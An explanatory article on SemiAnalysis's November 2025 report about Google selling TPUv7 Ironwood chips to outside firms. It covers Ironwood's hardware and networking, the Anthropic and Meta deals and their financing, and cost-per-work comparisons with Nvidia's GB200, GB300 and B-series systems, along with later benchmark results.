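# SemiAnalysis on Google's sale of TPUv7 Ironwood chips to outside firms

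## The report, the Ironwood chip, and the change from renting to selling

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for artificial intelligence (AI). Google uses TPUs both to make AI models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Most other companies do this work on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Until 2025, outside companies could use TPUs for large AI work only by renting time on them through Google's cloud.

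Patel, Xie and Nishball described the end of this arrangement in *TPUv7*, a report that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 28 November 2025. They wrote that Google was now selling TPUs to several firms for use in their own data centers, which made it a direct rival to Nvidia as a chip supplier. They estimated that Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, did the same useful work for much less money than Nvidia's comparable systems. They argued that this put Nvidia's hold on the market at risk, since AI companies could already get better terms from Nvidia by threatening to buy TPUs.

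SemiAnalysis relies on subscriptions from investors and other institutions, who pay for its models. These are large sets of estimates of who is ordering which chips, where new data centers are being built and what a working chip costs per hour. The report is partly an advertisement for the models. Patel and colleagues tell readers that paying clients heard about the TPU sales in August 2025, well before the stock market reacted, and they print the address of the sales desk. Most of the report's cost and price figures come from the same models, so they are an outside firm's estimates of what Google pays Broadcom, which co-designs and supplies TPUs, and of what Google charges its largest customers.

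The free part of the report covers the sales, costs, hardware and software. Only paying subscribers can read the rest, which gives SemiAnalysis's view of what this means for Nvidia and compares the next TPU generation with Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin.

### From Google's data centers to other people's

Google began making TPUs because staff forecast that demand for AI computing would outgrow the company's infrastructure as research teams prepared to launch speech recognition worldwide, according to Gartenberg (2024) in *TPU transformation*, a history that Google published. Patel and colleagues date the forecast to 2013 and say that Google would have needed twice as many data centers. They say the first chips went into production in 2016, but Google gives a date one year earlier. Jouppi (2017) wrote in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* that TPUs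 had run in the company's data centers since 2015.

Google began renting out TPUs through its cloud on 12 February 2018. It charged $6.50 an hour for a board of four chips, billed by the second, according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*. Supply was limited, and customers might have to queue, according to TOP500's *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*. When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it still sold neither TPUs nor systems containing them, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025). The one minor exception was a smaller version of the TPU, which Google had offered for sale since 2018, according to the encyclopedia article *Tensor Processing Unit*. Ironwood is the first data center TPU that customers can buy.

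Renting and buying differ in who controls the chip.

| | Cloud rental | Direct sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip | Google | The customer |
| Who houses it | Google | The customer, or a data center company that the customer hires |
| Who pays if it stands idle | Google, except for hours that the customer has committed to buy | The customer |
| Who can withdraw access | Google, within the terms of the contract | Google has no switch to turn, but it still controls software updates and further supply |

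In practice, the difference between renting and selling is less sharp. A cloud customer that signs for several years pays whether or not it uses the chips, so it bears most of the risk of idle capacity during that period. Google keeps the risk that nobody will want the aging chips afterwards, which in a direct sale passes to the buyer. A buyer also still depends on Google's software. In November 2025 Google had not released the source code of the compiler that turns programs into TPU instructions, or of the software that runs them, and Patel and colleagues complained that users could not find out why their programs failed. The seller may also be a company other than Google, as in the Anthropic deal, where Patel and colleagues say Broadcom sells the finished racks.

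Google confirmed the change in stages. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google would soon deliver TPUs to a small number of chosen customers to install at their own sites. He said that trading firms and some AI laboratories wanted this, and that the extra volume helped Google spread its costs. Electricity may be another reason, because a chip in a customer's building uses the customer's supply, and Patel and colleagues thought power was the main limit on how fast Google could install TPUs itself.

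Deliveries began in the second quarter of 2026, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected most of the revenue from its existing sale agreements in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google has since added ways of supplying TPUs that fit neither column of the table. One is through other cloud providers, including Oracle, as Haranas (2026) reported in October in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Another is through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

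Renting remains the larger business. Ordinary cloud contracts made up most of the $462 billion in future business that Google Cloud had under contract at the end of March 2026. Google puts its own needs ahead of those of both buyers and renters. Pichai said on the same call that when he allocates computing power, he starts with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needs to train its leading models. That priority affects buyers while they wait for delivery, and it can affect renters again whenever a contract comes up for renewal.

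### The chip

Most of the arithmetic in a large AI model is matrix multiplication. The computer represents text as lists of numbers and multiplies them by large tables of weights, which are numbers learned in training. A TPU contains a unit built for this multiplication. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a later SemiAnalysis article (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), describes the unit as a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip loads weights into the cells and keeps them there while input numbers stream in from the edge. Each cell multiplies the number that reaches it by its weight, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to the next cell. The finished results come out on the far side, without any slow transfers to and from memory partway through the calculation.

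A grid of this size performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps each clock cycle, four times as many as the 128-by-128 grid in TPUs up to the fifth generation, but only when the data fill it. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the tables that relate words to one another are 128 numbers wide in one direction. They fill only half the grid, so the steps that use them run at half speed at best, no matter how skilled the programmer is.

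Chip makers state speed in FLOPs per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Ironwood's peak is 4,614 trillion FLOPs per second at 8-bit precision and 2,307 trillion at 16-bit, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Some accounts mistakenly give the larger figure for 16-bit arithmetic, which is twice the chip's actual peak at that precision.

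The report compares Ironwood with the GB200 and GB300, systems that combine Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs with its own general-purpose processors, with 72 GPUs in a rack. Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit FLOPs per second for a GB200 rack, or 10,000 trillion per GPU. That figure assumes sparsity, a regular pattern of zeros among the weights that the GPU can skip. Without sparsity the speed is half that, so SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 trillion per GPU in its table. It makes the same correction to Nvidia's GB300 rack figures.

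| Per chip | Ironwood | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOPs per second) | 2,307 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 4,614 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit | no native support | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 192 | 186 usable | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 7.4 | 8 | 8 |

Ironwood is about 8% behind on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and on memory speed, a gap that Patel and colleagues round to 10%. Memory speed matters most in inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new fragment of text it produces. At 7.4 terabytes per second, Ironwood takes about 26 milliseconds to read its full memory, so with a model that filled that memory it could make fewer than 40 passes a second. Chips compensate by serving many users in each pass.

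Nvidia's clearest leads are in 4-bit arithmetic and in memory, where the GB300 has 50% more than Ironwood. xpu.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?* pointed to both in April 2025 but rated the two companies' 8-bit speeds as equal. Ironwood also arrived about a year after Blackwell. Cloud customers got general access around the end of 2025, after the announcement in insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). Google has since released an eighth generation, which includes an inference chip, the TPU 8i, that handles 4-bit numbers, unlike Ironwood.

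### Why the system counts for more than the chip

For most of their history, TPUs had published specifications well behind those of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues attribute this partly to Google's caution, since it accepted lower speeds in return for chips that broke down less often. They also point to Google's main AI workload until 2023, choosing search results and advertisements, which takes less arithmetic for each piece of data than a language model does. They argue that Google still matched Nvidia because of the way it connected its chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so even a fast chip sits idle while it waits for the others.

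An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips in 16 trays of four. Google wires them as a cube with four chips on each side, and each chip links directly to six neighbors, two along each of the three directions. Where a chip on the outside of the cube has no neighbor, its link wraps around to the chip on the opposite face. This layout, called a torus, turns each row of four into a ring and cuts the longest path between two chips from nine steps to six.

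Links inside the cube run over copper. Those that leave through a face use optical fiber, and counting them is simple. A cube has six faces with 16 chips on each, so it needs 6 × 16 = 96 optical links, or 1.5 for each of its 64 chips. Counting by position gives the same answer:

- 8 chips in the interior need no optical link
- 24 chips in the middle of a face need one each, which makes 24
- 24 chips along the edges need two each, which makes 48
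- 8 corner chips need three each, which makes 24

The fibers lead to optical circuit switches, devices that use mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. Each switch holds a fixed path open until an operator changes it. This saves power and time compared with an ordinary network switch, which turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and sends it on. The optical switches can connect a cube's faces back to each other, so that the rack works alone, or connect the top of one cube to the bottom of a second, so that the two become a single block of 128 chips. The racks can be anywhere in the building.

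Each switch has 144 inputs and 144 outputs and handles one of the 16 positions on a pair of opposite faces. The three pairs of faces therefore need 48 switches, which can connect up to 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. A group of that size shares 1.77 petabytes of memory, according to Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*. Nvidia's fast internal network connects only the 72 GPUs within a rack, and GPUs in different racks communicate over slower links.

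Nvidia's smaller group has the advantage that any of its 72 GPUs can reach any other in one hop through a central switch, whereas a message in Google's torus passes from neighbor to neighbor. In a block of 1,024 TPUs, arranged 8 by 8 by 16, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. SemiAnalysis credits the one-hop design for the GB200's strength in serving models that split their weights into many specialized parts, spread over dozens of chips. Google evidently saw the problem too. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the TPU 8i replaces the torus with a layout that needs about seven hops at a similar size, while the TPU 8t, the training chip of the same generation, keeps the torus. The case for Google's network is therefore strongest in training, where the work can spread over thousands of chips.

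Even there, customers seldom use all 9,216 chips as one block. Google Cloud lists common configurations of 4 to 2,048 chips. A training job needs a complete torus, so one dead rack stops the whole block until the switches bring in a replacement. This happens more often when a job uses more racks. If each rack works 99.9% of the time, all 32 racks of a 2,048-chip block will be working about 97% of the time, and all 144 racks of the full group about 87%. The smaller block can also draw a replacement from the other 112 racks, while a job that fills the whole group has no spares. Patel and colleagues write that blocks of thousands of chips are nonetheless common, and a 2,048-chip block is already 28 times the size of Nvidia's.

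## The Anthropic and Meta deals, as reported and as they developed

SemiAnalysis's main evidence that Google had begun supplying TPUs for other companies' data centers was a deal with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 23 October 2025, five weeks before the report, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs. It valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Anthropic gave the same figures and added that it would keep using Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. Both companies described the deal as an expansion of Anthropic's use of Google Cloud, and neither mentioned Broadcom or a sale of chips.

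### The reported split between sale and rental

Patel and colleagues wrote that Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 of the million Ironwoods in finished racks for about $10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. They estimated the rental at $42 billion of contracted future revenue, which would be most of the $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog in the third quarter of 2025. The rental could count toward that increase only if the companies signed by the end of September, more than three weeks before they announced the deal.

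These estimates work out at $25,000 for each Ironwood sold and $70,000 for each one rented. The rental price includes the building, electricity, staff and Google's profit, while a buyer still has to pay for the first three, which helps explain the gap. At the $1.60 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic would pay, $70,000 buys 43,750 hours, or just under five years of continuous use. The estimates are consistent with each other, but they all come from SemiAnalysis, so this does not independently confirm them.

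### Why Google guaranteed the rent

Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic planned to have Fluidstack look after the 400,000 chips. Fluidstack is a neocloud, a newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It would install, cable and test the racks and do the hands-on maintenance. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining would supply the data centers. Both were cryptocurrency miners. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so they already had the power contracts and electrical equipment that AI companies were short of.

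Google could have leased space from the miners directly. Patel and colleagues thought its bureaucracy was an obstacle, because Google often took up to three years to get from first talks with a new data center supplier to a signed agreement. Fluidstack could move faster but lacked Google's credit, so Google promised to pay the data center's owner if Fluidstack could not pay its rent. Google does not record such promises as debt on its balance sheet.

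The guarantee addresses a mismatch between the life of the chips and the length of the lease. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a cluster of AI chips at four to five years. A large data center lease usually runs for 15 years or more, and the building takes about eight years to earn back its cost. If the rent comes in evenly, the owner has recovered half the cost after four years and a little over 60% after five. By then the first chips are near the end of their useful life, and the owner depends on Fluidstack to find money for new chips and customers to use them. Over a 15-year lease with five-year chips, Fluidstack would have to do this twice.

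Most lenders would not accept that risk from a young company, but they will lend against Google's promise to pay. The chips still age just as fast, but Google now bears the risk. Patel and colleagues believed this arrangement had already become the standard way to finance neoclouds' data centers. They also thought Fluidstack and the miners had an opportunity in TPU hosting because neoclouds backed by Nvidia, such as CoreWeave, had good reason to avoid rival chips.

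### From a sale to a lease

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, nearly all of it in the United States. Broadcom wrote in a regulatory filing that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Tom's Hardware reported that this was in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026 and depended on Anthropic's continued commercial success. The filing supports SemiAnalysis's account of Broadcom as a direct supplier to Anthropic.

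SemiAnalysis seems to have been less accurate about who would own the chips. In May 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). Anthropic would use the chips in data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

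Quartz (2026) described the finished deal in June. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the chips does not raise enough to repay the lenders. The largest part of that, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no backing from Broadcom and pays 8.5%, partly because it lacks the guarantee and partly because it ranks below the backed debt.

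A second, larger vehicle followed on 26 October, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). It will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports the value of the equipment, this time up to the amount of the senior debt.

Anthropic may still have bought some chips outright, but its accounts suggest it bought far fewer than the 400,000 that SemiAnalysis described. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At $25,000 each, that would pay for about 19,000 Ironwoods, less than 5% of the 400,000, even if Anthropic had bought nothing else. By the end of June it had also signed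 about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These figures would not include a large purchase later in the year.

A finance company owns the leased chips and rents them to Anthropic. Anthropic avoids paying the full price upfront but, like a buyer, bears the cost of idle chips. The chips are still outside Google's cloud, as SemiAnalysis reported.

### The commitments in Anthropic's prospectus

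Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, made many of the contract terms public on 26 October 2026. The third revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November.

The original prospectus put Anthropic's minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The amendment of 2 November raised it to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also listed a five-year Broadcom lease with rent of $125.2 billion before interest.

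| Arrangement | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google minimum, April 2026 to July 2033 | $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity that Anthropic must pay for even if it does not use it |
| Further TPU capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion, an estimate | Capacity from Google and other suppliers |
| Broadcom lease, five years | $125.2 billion | Rent for TPUs outside Google's cloud |
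| Broadcom notes | Up to $42 billion | Credit for paying part of the Broadcom rent |

The Google minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, roughly twice the yearly amount in SemiAnalysis's estimate if the $42 billion rental was to last five years. The later contract may have absorbed the earlier rental or come on top of it. Zinner wrote that Anthropic must pay any shortfall below the minimum and can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The estimate for 2028 to 2031 is less firm because the final sum depends on prices and on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

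The Broadcom lease is part of Anthropic Direct, a program through which Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Forlini reported that outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. SemiAnalysis described a similar division of work for Fluidstack and the miners, on a much smaller scale.

The earlier mismatch in contract lengths has also returned. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic will need new chips, and the revenue to pay for them, long after the first leases end.

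*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gave a higher total of $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment leases. The $36 billion difference is about the size of the Apollo and Blackstone financing, so the higher total may include that lease, but the similar amounts are the only evidence for this.

The $42 billion in SemiAnalysis's report is an estimate of what Anthropic would pay Google to rent TPUs. The $42 billion of Broadcom notes is unrelated credit from Broadcom that could finance about a third of the $125.2 billion rent, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

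Anthropic never receives this money as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explained from the contracts that Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, when the quarterly rent falls due. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years at the normal rate. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

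Anthropic may find this credit hardest to use when it needs it most. Anthropic warned investors, KSL reported, that certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and also limit its use of the notes to pay that rent. In late 2026, however, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than the $69.8 billion in commitments to all suppliers that Sean calculated would fall due in the year after September. Those commitments equaled about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

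Google is also helping to finance Anthropic. According to Zinner, it bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Together, the two sums equal about a quarter of what Anthropic must spend with Google. The money helps Anthropic pay its bills, but it is not a discount, because Google gets shares in return.

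Alphabet's 2026 regulatory filings mention only "a private company" and do not name Anthropic, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The public terms of the cloud contract therefore come from the customer's side.

### Meta and the other expected buyers

SemiAnalysis told its clients on 7 November 2025 that Meta would be a large TPU customer. Later that month, the press reported talks between Meta and Google, and in February 2026 it reported a contract to rent TPUs.

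In October 2026 Google announced that Meta was using TPUs in production, meaning in its regular operations. Meta could be doing this with chips it rents in Google's data centers, so the announcement doesn't show that Meta has TPUs in its own buildings. It is good evidence that another leading AI developer wanted TPUs, but much weaker evidence that Google had become a seller of hardware.

Patel and colleagues also named OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and xAI as possible customers, but reported no signed sales to them. OpenAI had not yet used any TPUs when the report appeared, though Patel and colleagues believed that the threat of switching had already lowered its Nvidia costs. Elon Musk's xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which now supplies computing power to others. Anthropic, the largest customer in SemiAnalysis's account of TPU sales, agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based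 capacity from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, Zinner reported, though either side can end the agreements early.

### The wider sales effort and the first deliveries

By October 2026 Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers. Most of them probably rent the chips, since Google had planned to deliver TPUs to only a few customers' own sites.

Alphabet's date for its first deliveries, the second quarter of 2026, is consistent with the Broadcom sale, since the finance company Apollo set up was acquiring chips for Anthropic around the end of that quarter. It is harder to tell whether Alphabet and SemiAnalysis were describing the same chips. If Broadcom sells a rack to Anthropic or a leasing company, Alphabet would not normally count the full price as revenue, because the buyer pays Broadcom.

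Alphabet may have counted Anthropic's racks among its deliveries and received a payment for its part in the design. Or it may have counted separate sales to the trading firms and AI laboratories that Pichai mentioned, in which case Broadcom could have supplied Anthropic earlier without contradicting Alphabet's date.

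## The cost comparison with Nvidia and the tests of it

Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood is cheaper to use than Nvidia's comparable chips, both because an hour on it costs less and because a skilled customer gets more useful work out of that hour.

### What an hour costs

SemiAnalysis compares chips by total cost of ownership (TCO), the hourly cost of a working chip, including purchase, networking, power, building and financing. Google pays Broadcom a high profit margin on each TPU, but Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's margin is higher and that Nvidia earns it on processors, switches, memory and cables as well as on GPUs. They put Nvidia's prices at about four times its costs, a gross margin of 75%. They estimated that an Ironwood therefore costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200.

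Outside customers also pay Google's margin. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour for each Ironwood it rents, up to 30% less than a GB200 costs and 41% less than a GB300. These percentages imply hourly costs of about $2.29 for the GB200, $2.71 for the GB300 and $1.28 for Google to run an Ironwood itself. Google would then keep about 32 cents of each $1.60.

The price fits the $42 billion rental over about five years, but this check may be circular because, according to the GPU rental company Spheron, SemiAnalysis calculated the price from the deal's total value and number of chips. Patel and colleagues said $1.60 was near the bottom of the range of prices they had heard. They expected Anthropic to get a special rate for its large order and its technical advice, so a smaller customer would probably save less.

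Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the point about margins in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Nvidia's margin might be 70%, but suppliers of custom chips such as TPUs earn about 65%, so their customers save very little. At those margins, chips that cost $100 to make would sell for $333 and $286, a difference of 14%.

Huang's figures could still allow a much larger saving if the two margins apply to different parts of the cost. Suppose a system costs $100 to make, half of it for the chips. Nvidia charges its 70% margin on everything, so the price is still $333. If Google pays the 65% margin only on the chips and gets the rest at cost, it pays $193, or 42% less. The real split is probably less favorable to Google, since other suppliers also take a profit, but similar margins do not rule out SemiAnalysis's estimate.

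### What useful work costs

A cheap hour is no bargain if the chip gets little done in it. Chips rarely come close to their peak speed in practice, because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a model's useful arithmetic achieves is called utilization, or MFU. SemiAnalysis's comparison comes down to one formula:

**cost per unit of useful work = hourly cost ÷ (peak speed × utilization)**

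Patel and colleagues assumed 30% utilization for training on the GB300, a figure they called a good rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs, and 40% for Anthropic's training on Ironwood. The table combines these figures with the chips' 16-bit peak speeds, in petaFLOPs (thousand trillion FLOPs) per second.

| | Ironwood at 40% | Ironwood at 30% | GB300 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $1.60 | $1.60 | $2.71 |
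| Peak speed (petaFLOPs per second) | 2.307 | 2.307 | 2.5 |
| Useful speed | 0.923 | 0.692 | 0.75 |
| Hourly cost per useful petaFLOP per second | $1.73 | $2.31 | $3.62 |
| Saving against the GB300 | 52% | 36% | |

The first column reproduces the 52% saving that Patel and colleagues reported for Anthropic. It also reproduces their break-even point, 19% utilization for Ironwood, at which it would cost as much as the GB300 per unit of work. With Google's own cost of $1.28, the formula gives a 62% saving and a break-even point of 15%, which also match the reported figures. The arithmetic is therefore sound, and the result depends on the costs and utilization used.

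If both chips run at 30% utilization, the saving falls to 36%. The lower hourly cost therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the reported advantage, after allowing for Ironwood's slightly lower peak speed. Compared with the cheaper GB200, Ironwood saves 43% under SemiAnalysis's assumptions and 24% at equal utilization.

### The case for 40%

Patel and colleagues expected higher utilization on Ironwood partly because Anthropic's staff include former Google experts on the TPU compiler, who can write code to suit both the chip and Anthropic's own models.

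Patel and colleagues also said that Nvidia overstates its chips' peak speeds. A chip maker calculates the peak by multiplying the operations in each clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. They said that Nvidia and its rival AMD use the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if only briefly. Under heavy load, the chip slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. Even in tests designed for maximum speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached only 70% to 80% of their advertised peak. Google made TPUs mostly for itself, so it had less reason to advertise a speed they could not sustain.

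This could account for the whole gap between 30% and 40%. If Blackwell can reach only 75% of its advertised peak, a GB300 at 30% utilization is achieving 40% of what it can do. With equally good software, an Ironwood that could sustain its full peak would also reach 40% utilization. But Patel and colleagues did not report a measurement of Ironwood's sustained speed. If it can sustain only 90% of its peak, the same reasoning gives 36% utilization and a saving of 47%.

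Nvidia's customers can improve their utilization too. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI company's software 50% faster, and sometimes two or three times faster. If a GB300 customer also reached 40% utilization, Ironwood's saving would return to 36%. To match the cost of an Ironwood at 40%, the GB300 would need about 63% utilization, which would be difficult because it reaches only 70% to 80% in ideal conditions.

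### A much worse result for an older TPU

In the week that SemiAnalysis published its report, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released results that favored Nvidia over Google. It had tested inference on Trillium, or TPUv6e, the generation before Ironwood. The firm divided each chip's rental price by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that it produced while giving each user 30 tokens a second. According to Aigazine, a million tokens from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Trillium, almost five times the H100 figure.

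Patel and colleagues objected to the price of $2.70 an hour for each Trillium chip, saying that no major customer paid close to this list price. Google's public prices partly support them, since a three-year commitment lowers the rate to $1.22, according to Spheron. At that rate the million tokens would cost about $2.32, still more than twice the H100's figure without any discount on the H100. Trillium would have to cost about 56 cents an hour to match the H100.

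Software must therefore explain much of the gap if Trillium was competitive. Patel and colleagues said that the test used a public program for running models on TPUs that was only a few months old. Google and Anthropic used their own, much faster software. This explanation is plausible, but the test may still have been fair for an ordinary customer, who had only the public software. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, said in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* that TPUs suit Google and experts who know the design, while Nvidia builds for a much wider range of operators.

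The result is weak evidence about Ironwood, because Ironwood has about six times Trillium's memory. Each chip can therefore hold more of a model and serve more users at once.

### SemiAnalysis tests Ironwood

In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published inference results for Ironwood on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark. They compared it with Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are Blackwell GPUs, in ordinary servers. Every chip ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 8-bit precision. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and the costs include both.

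A chip that serves more people at once produces more tokens in total, but each person gets them more slowly. Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared the chips at the same speed per user.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
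| Average wait for the first token, in the same test at 20 tokens a second | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. At 20 tokens a second, it gave 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But it produced only about 5% more tokens per chip than either, so most of its advantage came from SemiAnalysis's estimates of what the chips cost.

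SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a page of results for another model, lists hourly costs of $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. Combined with the results at 20 tokens a second, each figure implies an hourly cost of about $1.21 for Ironwood. At 100 tokens a second, the same costs imply that Ironwood produced about 14% fewer tokens per chip than the B200 and 18% fewer than the B300. It still produced more tokens per dollar at that speed, but only because SemiAnalysis estimated a lower hourly cost for it.

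The $1.21 is the estimated cost to an AI company that buys Ironwoods, so the results do not apply directly to renters. At Anthropic's estimated rental price of $1.60, a million tokens at the faster speed would cost about $0.24, more than on a B200 that the user owns. This does not show that renting an Ironwood costs more than renting a B200, because a company renting B200s would also pay the cloud provider's profit.

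A lower cost estimate for Nvidia's chips also weakens the original comparison. SemiAnalysis put the GB300 at $2.31 an hour in its July 2026 prices, down from the $2.71 that its 2025 percentages implied. If both figures cover the same expenses and Anthropic still pays $1.60, its 52% saving shrinks to 44%, or to 25% at equal utilization. A company that buys its Ironwoods at $1.21 an hour would save about 43% at equal utilization.

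### How far the September results reach

Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours preparing the software and made some changes specifically for Qwen3.5 on InferenceX. The software was still in private testing, so most customers could not yet get the same performance. Nvidia also tunes its software for benchmarks, and its public tools had been in development for much longer.

Other models may suit Ironwood less well. A model whose tables are too narrow, such as Llama 3 8B, leaves part of the TPU's multiplication grid empty. Ibarra and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's gpt-oss could fill at most a quarter of the grid during the steps that relate words to one another. They thought it made sense for Google to start with models that fitted the chip better.

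Ironwood's advantage also varied with how long a user waited for the whole answer. At a typical wait of 20 seconds, its cost per token was 8% below the B200's and 25% below the B300's. At around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper per token. The 50% and 96% leads came from a test with 256 simultaneous requests, where Ironwood took more than twice as long as the B300 to begin its answer. That delay matters in a conversation but much less in an overnight job.

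The comparison used 8-bit precision for every chip and so left out 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Ibarra and colleagues found that Nvidia kept its lead when its chips used 4-bit numbers, though this somewhat lowered the quality of the answers. A customer that can accept the lower quality has good reason to prefer Nvidia.

Nvidia's chips also did better when operators split the work between them. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory speed, so an operator can give these jobs to separate groups of chips and tune each group. Google had long done this for its own services, but the software for outside customers could not yet do it well. Ibarra and colleagues compared a GB300 rack that split the work with Ironwoods that did not. The GB300 gave about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, though Ironwood was competitive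 at short and long ones. At least part of this comparison used Google's internal cost of $1.03 an hour, which an outside customer would not get.

### The November results

SemiAnalysis published a broader set of tests in *The Iron(wood) Throne* on 5 November 2026 (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). In these tests, an AI agent works through many steps and keeps returning to a long record of what it has done, which is closer to how many customers now use models than a single prompt and answer. Outside software developers submitted the results for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

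| Model | Ironwood's performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Better than the GB300 at 8-bit precision at every speed, and at least level with the GB300 at 4-bit |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times that of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8-bit, but behind Nvidia at 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 | 1.15 to 2.5 times that of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and competitive with the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | Competitive, although its developers designed the model for GPUs |

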